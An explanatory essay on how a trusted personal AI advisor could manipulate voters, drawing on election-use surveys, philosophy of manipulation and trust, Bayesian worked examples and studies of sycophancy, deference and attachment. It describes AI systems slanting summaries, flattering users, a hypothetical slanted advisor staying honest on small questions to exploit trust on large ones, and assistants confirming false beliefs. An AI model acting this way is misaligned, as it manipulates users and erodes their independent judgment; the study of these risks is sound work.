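# How a trusted personal AI advisor can manipulate citizens

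## Personal AI advisors and what citizens ask them

A personal AI advisor is an AI assistant that one person consults repeatedly, across many parts of life, and relies on for judgement as well as facts. Some people use general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude this way, asking about health, work, relationships and, at election time, how to vote. Many people hope such an advisor will help its user see through manipulation by others, but an advisor that knows its user well and has their trust could also be a means of manipulating them.

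Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, comes close to the definition. As NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) recounts, he spent hours one September evening going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, which he also uses for meal planning and job hunting. He had it list the races, then asked whether he should describe his guiding principles, since it had once declined to discuss politics with him. ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, but could research the candidates using criteria he chose. Johnson told it that he usually votes Republican, unless the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. On immigration, where he leans left, ChatGPT described Senator Shelley Moore Capito's record on border enforcement. It had found less about her opponent, Rachel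 Fetty Anderson, and said it had avoided assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence.

Johnson wanted to work out which candidates best represented his values. In helping him, ChatGPT also determined which facts came first and how to treat the candidate with the thinner record, though it may have done so carefully. Johnson himself calls it a "people pleaser".

Chatbots recommend specific candidates to some voters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the mayoral run-off. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reporters posed as three New York voters (a liberal, an independent and a conservative) and gave identical requests to five chatbots. All five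 at first declined to recommend anyone. After two or three prompts, including a plea that the user was in a hurry, all but Gemini listed candidates who matched the voter's stated preferences.

### How an assistant is built and run

The answers come from a language model, which its developer builds in two stages. In the first, the developer has the model predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and adjusts it after each error. A model at this stage can continue almost any text in almost any voice. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, cites studies that found such models reflect a wide range of political opinion, both conservative and liberal.

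Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. People write examples of good answers or rate the model's own, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers that score well. Somebody has to decide what a good answer about abortion or taxation looks like, and that decision shapes the model, as do the raters' tastes. Summerfield and colleagues note that raters tend to reward replies that echo what the user already thinks, so a model can learn to be agreeable without anyone choosing to make it so.

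When someone like Johnson asks a question, the model receives more than the question. The company running the service first adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user normally does not see. These may cover tone, forbidden subjects and how to handle politics. The service may also add notes from past conversations. If the question calls for recent information, software runs a web search and inserts passages from the results. The model uses all of this text to write its reply, while the user sees only the conversation and perhaps some links.

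Companies use these layers to set their election policies. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), two Princeton researchers, compared the policies but did not test them. They found that OpenAI brings in vote counts from the Associated Press, while Anthropic triggers a web search when users ask about live results. Google generally restricted Gemini's election answers in 2024 and now allows them. The researchers found no standalone election policy for Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI or xAI's Grok, although Grok began directing users with election questions to a voting website in 2024.

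The layers also make an assistant harder to test. When the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good reported that chatbots often got voting rules wrong, Anthropic objected that part of the study had reached Claude through its programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. According to NPR, the nonprofit replied that it had compared the programming interface with the ordinary website and found similar results.

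Memory is the most important feature of a personal advisor. In 2024, Summerfield and colleagues described most models as generic and wrote that OpenAI was testing memory of user preferences. In autumn 2026, NPR reported that Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, was advising voters to hide their preferences when they research a ballot and to use incognito mode, so that the chatbot knows little about them. This is sensible advice, but anyone who follows it gives up most of what makes the advisor personal. In most experiments on AI influence, participants likewise spend only a few minutes with a chatbot that has no history with them, so the results can be applied only with caution to an advisor someone has used for many months.

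### How many people ask, and what for

The full tables in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) show that 42% of all US adults search for information with chatbots, which is 86% of the 49% who use chatbots at all. The data come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. The 42% figure is the most quoted American one. Prem and Kshirsagar report it correctly, but both NPR reports give it as a share of chatbot users, which would mean that only about a fifth of adults search with chatbots, half the true share.

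People use chatbots for more than searching. In the same tables, 20% of all adults get medical advice from chatbots (42% of chatbot users), 13% get news, 10% seek emotional support or advice, and 4% seek companionship. In Britain, King's College London (2026) found that one person in seven was using AI chatbots instead of contacting a family doctor or another health service.

Fewer people ask about elections. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8% of American adults do, based on a survey of 5,273 people in mid-October, three weeks before the vote. Of that 8%, 76% wanted to know where candidates stand, 71% were checking things they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all American adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

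Other American surveys give higher numbers, largely because their questions and respondents differ. About one voter in five told the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in September that they consult chatbots for election news and voting, a broader activity than looking up this year's races. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15% of voters in a May poll by Change Research planned to seek political information from chatbots. That poll measured intentions, and the firm recruited respondents through online advertisements and text messages. Pew's 8% is the better guide to actual use. The polling centre AP-NORC (2026) found that daily use of chatbots for any purpose rose from 6% of adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026.

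British figures are somewhat higher. The government's AI Security Institute found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had used chatbots to find information relevant to their choice at the 2024 general election. Before the local and devolved elections of May 2026, the think tank Demos put the figure at 20% of adults, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* (2026). Demos also counted AI search services, so the two figures are not evidence of a trend. Far fewer people ask for help with the decision itself. In Scotland, researchers at the University of Strathclyde found that 7% had used a chatbot to help decide whom to vote for, including 13% of those aged 16 to 24. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) puts the figure for the United Kingdom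 at nearly 5% before the May elections and reports that one voter in seven was open to the idea.

The best-known Dutch figure comes from a survey that asked over 1,000 citizens how likely they were to seek election advice from an AI tool. De León, Votta and colleagues (2025) reported the results shortly before the parliamentary election of October 2025. One in ten thought it likely, 13% were undecided and 77% thought it unlikely. Some later accounts describe the one in ten as planning to do so, which is a stronger claim. Online voting aids, questionnaires that match a voter's answers to party positions, still reach many more people. *Ervaringen van kiesgerechtigden bij de Tweede Kamerverkiezing 2025* (van de Koppel, 2026), based on a survey of 4,948 eligible voters conducted for the Dutch interior ministry, found that 63% had seen, heard or read something from them.

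The people who have let a chatbot help choose their vote are a small minority and younger than average. The surveys do not distinguish someone who asked a single question from someone like Johnson, who brought his ballot to an assistant he already used for everything else.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion here means any communication that changes what someone believes, wants or does, such as a doctor's warning or a campaign advertisement. It is not wrong in itself, and elections depend on it. Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its purpose or by getting around a person's judgement. These two criteria come from different strands of philosophy.

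Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), argue that manipulation is hidden influence. The manipulator steers a decision by exploiting a weakness in how the target decides, and the target cannot weigh or resist an influence they don't know about. This account fits digital technology well, since software can learn a person's weaknesses and exploit them unnoticed. It fits guilt trips less well, because a victim may recognize one and still give in.

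Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) handles that case better. By people's own standards, their beliefs should follow the evidence and their feelings should suit the situation. Noggle defines manipulation as trying to push someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from those standards. The guilt trip qualifies because it produces more guilt than the situation warrants, whether or not the victim notices.

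Suppose a voter asks an advisor about a ballot measure that would raise property tax to repair schools.

The voter might ask for the best case in favour and get one, with reasons, sources and a plain statement that it is one side. This is persuasion, and it may be very effective, but it is not manipulation under either account, because the purpose is open and the argument works only if the voter finds the reasons good.

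Or the voter might ask for a neutral summary and get four sentences on leaking roofs and one on cost, with no mention that the tax has no end date. Every sentence is true, but the voter assumes the summary is balanced and draws a conclusion that the full facts might not support. If someone arranged the summary to have that effect, it is manipulation on both views.

In the last case the voter already leans towards yes, and the advisor tells them they have clearly thought about this more carefully than most people. The compliment contains no information about the tax, but it raises the voter's confidence. Noggle would count this as manipulation, provided the flatterer knows the praise is undeserved. To call it manipulation, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would have to say that the voter sees the compliment but not how it influences them, which seems right in most cases and strained in some.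 Batista similarly worries that a chatbot user may "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

### Whether manipulation requires intent

Both philosophical accounts also require that the manipulator intend to manipulate. A human flatterer easily meets this condition, but a language model may not, because its slanted summary could have come from the training text or raters' preferences without anyone at the company wanting it or knowing about it.

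There are decent reasons to keep intent as a condition for manipulation. Without it, every misleading answer could count as manipulation, including honest mistakes, and the word would lose the accusation that makes it useful. A friend who sincerely passes on a bad argument has misled you without manipulating you. Requiring intent also identifies someone who can answer for what happened.

A citizen's judgement suffers equally whether or not anyone intended to influence it. Burtell and Woodside's *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and deliberately leaves out intent. One of its cases is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose task was to check whether the company's conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced through his conversations with LaMDA that it was sentient, although Google had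 no wish to persuade him of this. Another case is the companion chatbot Xiaoice, whose makers optimised it for the number of turns in a conversation. By their own count, it reached 23 per session, compared with nine in text conversations between people. The designers wanted longer conversations, and any change in users' beliefs would have been a by-product.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They judge a system's intent by its behavior, roughly by whether it acts as though it were choosing its outputs for their effect on the person. This avoids the question of what, if anything, a model wants. But the test is hard to apply in practice, because a single slanted answer looks the same whether it is part of such a pattern or an accident.

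Some researchers score the answers without considering anyone's intentions. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models relay party positions, identifies three ways an answer can undermine a citizen's judgement: distorting the facts, tilting the reader through tone and emphasis, and presenting unclear evidence as settled. Language models evaluate each answer by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text praises a party's stance or softens its rhetoric. However, the method judges one answer at a time, and an advisor's influence may build up over hundreds.

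The definition adopted above leaves room for both positions. Hiding a purpose requires someone who has one, such as an owner who orders a slant. But a slant can get around a person's judgement without anyone intending it, and an unplanned slant that reliably does this also falls within the definition. The distinction still matters for remedies, because an investigator can look for the order behind a deliberate slant, while an accidental one will come to light only if someone compares answers.

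### The advisor as protector

People already use chatbots in ways that give some support to the hope that a personal AI will protect its user. Seven in ten of the Americans who consult chatbots about the election use them to check claims they came across elsewhere. Summerfield and colleagues think models could automate fact-checking and expose users to a range of legitimate opinions, which they think social media has failed to do. Erikson argues that conventional voting aids attract educated and politically interested people, whereas a chatbot can answer anyone at their own level, at any hour and without judgement. She therefore thinks Brazil's electoral court went too far in March 2026 when it banned all chatbot voting advice.

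More ambitious proposals would have a personal AI read posts, advertisements and messages before the citizen sees them. It would drop what its user does not want and attach warnings to the rest, for example that an appeal quotes only half a sentence or invents a deadline. *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) argues for part of this. It proposes that a language model agent find and select content according to values the user states in ordinary language, replacing a feed that a platform tunes for its own ends. The idea becomes more attractive as persuasion becomes easier to automate and tailor, because a machine can inspect every message when a citizen with a job and a family cannot.

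The basic objection is that an advisor that protects its user from manipulation is also well placed to manipulate them. It has to read every message in order to screen them. To warn its user about appeals to a particular fear, it has to know about that fear, and its warnings are useless unless the user mostly believes them without checking. It also filters out messages, and people don't notice the absence of a message they never saw. Burtell and Woodside imagine a companion chatbot that asks its user what they thought of a televised debate, then steers the conversation towards doubts about one candidate. An advisor whose job was to point out misleading claims could do the same while appearing to protect its user.

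In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar respond to this danger by arguing that users, not platforms, must control their agents. That would deal with a hostile system prompt, but it would do less about any bias left in the underlying model by the post-training of the company that built it.

Citizens can also check one assistant's answers against another's. Tyler Black, a software executive in Nashville, does this when he researches local candidates. Batista considers it better than asking the same model twice, but told NPR he had seen no evidence that it works. Two models with similar training may well share a fault. Erikson proposes that independent auditors examine the advice. But auditors usually ask standard questions from a new account, and an advisor that draws on months of one person's conversations may answer that person differently.

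## How trust gives an advisor's word more weight

People check a trusted advisor's claims less often and change their minds more in response to them. Both habits are reasonable when the advisor deserves the trust. But because of them, a slanted answer can influence a long-time user more than it would influence an auditor or a first-time visitor who reads the same words.

### Trust as a reason to stop checking

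In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes one form of trust as a general disposition not to question something. Someone walking on firm ground doesn't think about it, but in a muddy field full of gopher holes they examine the ground before each step, and so rely on it without trusting it. Nguyen's other examples include a climbing rope and an online calendar, whose owner goes to the events it lists without questioning them. This kind of trust comes in degrees and can survive an occasional doubt. Nguyen thinks people need it because nobody has time to check everything they depend on.

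The drawback of trust is that it gives an outside source "a direct line into one's reasoning". Someone who asks an advisor which documents a tax form requires, and then gathers them without checking the answer, treats it much like their own memory. If they ask the same advisor next week what a ballot measure would do, they may accept that answer without checking it, out of habit.

Many philosophers would say that people can only rely on a calendar, not trust it. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier gives the example of Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. For Baier, trust depends on another person's good will. She defines it as accepted vulnerability to ill will that is possible but not expected.

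A language model may have no goodwill or ill will, so on Baier's account the user's trust would have to rest with the company behind it. Nguyen discusses a similar proposal by Sanford Goldberg, that someone who feels betrayed by a broken phone is really blaming its makers. Nguyen replies that some technologies, including machine-learning algorithms, have developed beyond their makers' understanding, and that a climber with an old rope needs to know how worn it is, whatever the manufacturer intended. An advisor's user depends on both the model and the company, since a well-meaning company can release a slanted model and any company can change a sound model's standing instructions overnight.

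Baier also thinks trust has limits. One person trusts another with a particular thing and allows them some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has overstepped, even if they meant well. Similarly, a voter might trust an advisor to find out what a measure says, but not to decide which of its effects matter most. This limit is hard to keep to in practice, because anyone who summarizes a measure has to choose which effects to mention.

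In her lectures *Trust*, Baier (1991) calls trust an alternative to vigilance. A person who trusts lets someone else decide how best to serve their welfare and is willing to wait before asking for an account of what was done. She warns that exploitation can go unnoticed for long periods "because it is bland and friendly".

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, doubt that people switch off their vigilance so completely. They compare conversation to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other enough to stroll, but they keep watching, mostly without being aware of it, for anyone absent-minded or aggressive, and they pay more attention when something looks wrong. They argue that vigilance is the opposite of blind trust and that ordinary trust depends on it.

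Some experiments seem to show that people automatically believe what they read. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave participants statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues object that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. They point to a later experiment by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, which found no automatic belief in statements whose falsity would matter to a reader, such as "Patrick is a good father".

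If they are right, a voter with strong views on abortion will probably read an advisor's answer about abortion carefully. The same voter may pay much less attention to an answer about a water board or a bond issue, where the voter has little at stake and little knowledge to check the answer against.

Sperber and colleagues also argue that the main risk in believing other people comes from their interests and honesty rather than their competence, since others make mistakes about as often as we do and know things we don't. An advisor's users get a good deal of evidence about its competence, because they see when a recipe fails or code crashes, but much less about whose interests its answers serve.

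### What an endorsement is worth

In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little says the central puzzle of persuasion is why people listen to someone they know is trying to change their beliefs. His explanations include that the two sides share an interest and that the speaker cares about their reputation. In either case, the listener has to judge what kind of source the speaker is. We can calculate how much depends on that judgement using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

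The voter from the previous section, who asks about a property tax for school repairs, wants to know whether the measure is good by their own values and initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. The advisor endorses the measure, but it could be either impartial, endorsing 80% of good measures and 20% of bad ones, or slanted, endorsing this measure whether it is good or bad.

Suppose the voter is 95% sure that the advisor is impartial. If the measure is good, the chance of an endorsement is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.81. If the measure is bad, the chance is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24. The voter initially thought the measure was equally likely to be good or bad, so an endorsement raises their belief that it is good from 50% to 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.24), or about 77%. The same steps give the other rows.

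| Voter's confidence that the advisor is impartial | Chance of endorsement if the measure is good | Chance of endorsement if it is bad | Belief that the measure is good, after the endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.24 | 77% |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 52% |

In general, if the voter thinks the advisor impartial with probability *p*, their belief rises to (1 − 0.2*p*) ÷ (2 − *p*).

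If the advisor is actually slanted, its endorsement contains no information, and the trusting voter has moved 27 points for no good reason. But if the advisor is impartial, the suspicious voter is also mistaken, ending up at 52% when the advice justified 80%.

If the advisor recommends voting against the measure, the voter's belief falls to 20% however suspicious they were beforehand, because only an impartial advisor would give that advice. People reason this way when they take special notice of politicians who criticize their own party. This reasoning only works if people know which way the source would lean.

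The endorsement should also change what the voter thinks of the advisor. Suppose half of all measures are good, an impartial advisor endorses only those, and a slanted one endorses them all. Each endorsement then halves the odds that the advisor is impartial. A voter who is 95% confident that the advisor is impartial starts with odds of 19 to 1. After five endorsements in a row, all favouring the same side, the odds should be 19 to 32, which lowers the voter's confidence to 37%.

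So a voter who kept count could catch a crude slant within one long ballot. But someone who trusts in Nguyen's sense doesn't keep count, so they stay at 95% and give the fifth endorsement as much weight as the first. An advisor that slanted only some of its answers would also take much longer to catch.

### How a slanted advisor earns trust

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models how trust develops when one person has to depend on another whose motives are uncertain. In these models, people can show that they are reliable only through their actions, and they become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information or performing useful services. This gives someone with other aims a reason to behave like a friend, and Sobel describes the situations in which that person then gains by exploiting the resulting reputation.

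Such an advisor can tell the truth about small matters to gain influence over large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a voter thinks an advisor is equally likely to be impartial or slanted. The voter believes that a slanted advisor would give a self-serving answer to half of all small questions, for instance by recommending a sponsor's product, and that an impartial one never would. Each time the voter checks a small answer and finds it honest, the odds that the advisor is impartial double. After four honest answers, the odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. The advisor's endorsement of the school tax would have raised the voter's belief to 60% at the start, but now raises it to 77%.

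The slanted advisor has given up four small gains to reach this point, which is worthwhile if whoever controls it cares much more about the tax than about the sponsor's product.

But the voter's reasoning assumes that a slanted advisor would give in to temptation half the time, and a patient one would answer every small question honestly. A voter who understood this would learn nothing from the honest answers about whether the advisor was slanted, and would stay at even odds. Honesty on small matters builds credibility only to the extent that people expect dishonest advisors to be dishonest about them.

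Sobel's theory also gives a reason for optimism, since it helps explain how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. An advisor that wants people to keep consulting it has an incentive to stay honest, and a company that sells subscriptions could lose a lot if its customers caught it deceiving them.

Bad advice damages an advisor's reputation only if its customers find out about it. If an advisor gets a tax form wrong, the tax office may well write to the customer about the error. But a voter who read a lopsided summary of a school tax measure learns only whether the measure passed, not how they would have voted after reading a balanced summary. On questions like this, an advisor could exploit its reputation many times without losing it.

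An owner who adds one political instruction to an otherwise accurate service can immediately exploit the trust that users already have in it. That trust also leads users to give more weight to an accidental slant left over from post-training. Neither case requires the AI to plan to earn trust and exploit it later.

### Whether trust should carry over, and whether it does

A voter can't judge an advisor's political impartiality from its accurate help with recipes or tax forms if a slanted advisor would be equally accurate on those tasks. Evidence favours one explanation over another only when it is more likely under the first. If impartial and slanted advisors both answer 95% of tax questions correctly, a hundred correct answers should not change the voter's opinion of the advisor's politics.

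The voter could reasonably treat correct tax answers as evidence of impartiality if they thought slanted advisors made more mistakes. Suppose slanted advisors got only 90% of tax questions right, perhaps because a company that is careless about politics is careless about everything. Each correct answer would then multiply the odds of impartiality by about 1.06, and twenty of them would raise the voter's confidence from 50% to about 75%. But there is little reason to expect this pattern when the slant is deliberate, because the owner can change what an assistant says about one party without changing its arithmetic, and has good reason to keep the arithmetic accurate.

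Good tax advice gives the voter some evidence that the advisor is generally competent, which makes even a slanted advisor more persuasive. Suppose the voter concludes that the advisor, if impartial, would be right about ballot measures 90% of the time instead of 80%. At 95% trust, an endorsement raises their belief to 86% instead of 77%.

There is some evidence that people rely on one assistant across very different parts of life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations with Claude, describes a group of users who compulsively consulted it about medicine, law, parenting, work and relationships. Another group treated its guidance on nearly everything as authoritative, including its tarot and astrology readings.

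These users' trust may not have spread from one subject to another. They may have tested the assistant separately on each subject, or had nobody else to ask. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. Many people also seem to keep politics separate from the subjects they discuss with a chatbot. Most Americans who use chatbots don't ask them about elections, although some may have had no questions.

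Researchers could determine whether trust earned through household help carries over to politics. They would give some people several weeks of accurate household help from an assistant, then show everyone the same political answer from it. If the answer changed the experienced users' views more than the newcomers', trust would have carried over.

### What people hand over in real conversations

 

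Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they used language models to read the conversations. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, and software then grouped similar conversations and summarized them.

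Sharma and colleagues explain their three categories with the example of a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The assistant might convince the resident that the forest is degraded scrubland, which would distort their view of reality. It might get the facts right but press the resident, without their noticing, to put economic needs first, which would distort their value judgement. Or the resident might have it write a public comment that doesn't express what they think, which would distort their action. The ratings measure the potential for each distortion, because it is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what a person values or what they did next.

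Severe cases were rare. The potential for severe distortion of reality, where the assistant confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe cases in the other two categories were less common, but each category had more than one per 10,000 conversations. A value judgement case counts as severe when the user systematically hands over moral judgement, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

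The rates were much higher when moderate cases were included. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle then qualified in at least one category, as did about 5% of those on healthcare and about 5% on society and culture, which presumably includes political conversations. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

In conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements, users nearly always asked directly for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong", and rarely pushed back on the answer. Most verdicts concerned people in the user's life, but in one group of conversations the assistant also judged public figures and institutions.

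The study also rated how far users treated the assistant as an authority, most often as an expert, mentor or advisor. The more they did so, the more often conversations with distortion potential also showed signs of actual distortion. Of the four risk factors examined, this one and emotional attachment had the strongest associations. This fits the idea that trust adds weight to advice, but it is only a correlation. The same model also made both ratings from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could raise both.

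The classifier has other weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts a "mild" conversation rated "moderate" as a success. The 8% and 5% figures depend on the boundary between those two levels. The screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The classifier also flagged some users who had made the assistant call *them* "Master".

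A more serious limitation for studying political influence is that ordinary trust leaves little trace in a transcript. Someone can read a one-sided summary of a ballot measure, thank the assistant and leave without showing any sign of deference. The guidelines count biased information as a moderate case, but Opus 4.5 would have to notice the bias, and omitted facts are easy to overlook. The study therefore measures conspicuous deference, and its low percentages are weak evidence of how many people take an assistant's word without checking. It also analyzes each conversation separately, so it cannot track how a user's trust grows over months.

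### When people rely too much or too little

People over-rely on advice when they shift their judgment more than the source's reliability warrants, and they discount it when they shift their judgment less than that. Which they do may depend on how soon they learn the result.

In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that users had acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, relatives and people they were dating messages that the assistant drafted. Many regretted it immediately, and some wrote that they should have trusted their own intuition. Most users who had adopted false beliefs continued to believe them.

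Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude follow the same pattern. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated interactions, users rated conversations above average when they had apparently come to believe something false, and well below average when the conversation had led them to act against their values. Someone who sends a bad message to a former partner can find out within hours that it was a mistake, but someone with a false belief may never find out that it is false. Errors in political advice are mostly of the second kind, so people could over-rely on it for a long time. However, these conversations are extreme cases, and few of them concern politics.

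Ratings are unlikely to correct the problem, because conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential received above-average approval in all three categories. The researchers then examined a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during post-training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to invite deference. The answers it chose took over the user's judgement about as often as answers picked without it.

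Experiments can show more directly whether people act on advice. Sharma and colleagues cite a randomized trial of sustained AI use by Luettgau and colleagues (2025). According to its title, people readily follow personal advice from AI, but doing so does not improve their well-being. This suggests over-reliance but doesn't prove it, because the advice may have been sensible and made no difference. Personal advice also differs from political advice, where people can often rely on party loyalty instead.

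People often discount an advisor's word by not asking for it at all, and most citizens in the Dutch survey expected not to ask. Those who do ask are probably more trusting than average, so surveys of the whole public may understate how much weight an advisor's word has with its actual users.

A general warning about AI would not help people tell good advice from bad. In the worked example, a warning that cut the voter's trust from 95% to 10% would reduce the effect of an endorsement from 27 points to 2, whether the endorsement was slanted or honest. To tell them apart, the voter needs evidence about how this advisor handles politics, such as its answers to matching questions about both sides.

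## Emotional attachment to AI assistants

Attachment is an emotional bond that leads people to seek an assistant out, confide in it and miss it when it is gone. Attachment and trust can each exist without the other. A voter can accept an advisor's account of a ballot measure without checking it, yet feel nothing when the company shuts the service down. Someone else can be very fond of a chatbot that they know gets facts wrong.

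People give more weight to what an advisor says when they trust it. Emotional attachment to an AI assistant might make them easier to influence in other ways, because attached users talk to the assistant for longer, tell it more about themselves and may not want to fall out with it.

### How attachment forms

An AI assistant is available at any hour, doesn't tire of a subject and has no troubles of its own to discuss. Regular use alone seems to make people feel closer to it. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. With each session, participants felt closer to the chatbot, described the conversations as more intimate and became more willing to take its advice. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than a friend or an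 expert. However, every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show how much their answers would have changed over five days without one.

Participants whose chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations felt no closer to it than those whose chatbot had no memory. The rate at which they revealed personal details grew faster with the memory chatbot, although they didn't report confiding more. Memory may therefore affect how much information an advisor has about its user more than how the user feels about the advisor.

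According to social penetration theory, which the psychologists Altman and Taylor set out in 1973, relationships deepen as two people tell each other more about themselves, including increasingly private things. A language model can produce sentences about its feelings and past even though it has no private life to reveal, and the user may respond as they would to a friend's confidences. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) lists human-sounding language, displays of memory and emotional responsiveness among the cues that lead people to attribute human qualities to a chatbot.

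AI assistants often express warmth by agreeing with their users. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of AI that frequently affirmed its users' views. Over three weeks in one study, participants became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family, and grew less satisfied with their real social lives. Given a choice of styles, most preferred the affirming one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

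Attachment also depends on what people believe they are talking to. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Heinrichs and Schiller, 2026) found that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. A bond with one chatbot may also affect how someone sees the next. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people's perceptions of their own AI companion strongly predicted how they perceived a generic chatbot not designed for companionship, though some of them may simply be quick to see any chatbot as a person.

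### The British relationship-seeking trial

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) reports the most informative experiment on attachment. The study, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences, gradually revealed more about "itself" and showed an interest in the user. At the other extreme, the model was formal and distant.

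The researchers produced these differences inside the model, Meta's Llama 3.1. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces each word. The researchers trained a single list of numbers, called a steering vector, on thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one distant. Adding this vector to the model's own numbers at one of the middle layers made the relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. They controlled the strength of the effect by multiplying the vector before adding it, using five settings from −1 to +1, with the unaltered model at 0.

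The researchers steered the model instead of using a system prompt instruction, which would have been simpler, because users can get a model to depart from its instructions. When the researchers tested requests such as "act more like a tool", models following a written instruction shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

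In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions roughly a month later.

The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking model (settings above 0) with those who had a distant one (settings below 0). The first seven rows use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two use standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread.

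| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by and connected to the model | +10.3 |
| Relying on the model | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Finding the model helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
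| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The helpfulness row shows that attachment can grow without people finding an assistant any more useful. Most of the increases are modest, and they come from comparing a friendly model with a deliberately distant one. Attachment peaked at the moderate setting of +0.5 and was weaker at +1, where the friendliness seems to have put people off. When the researchers scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, the median model released in 2025 scored about +0.3, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

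The relationship-seeking models lost much of their appeal over the month. Participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the distant models in the first session, but only four points more by the twentieth. Feelings of being understood also declined. But sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about two points a week overall, and slightly faster for people with relationship-seeking models. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They classified 23% of participants as showing this pattern. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one, about one more person showed it.

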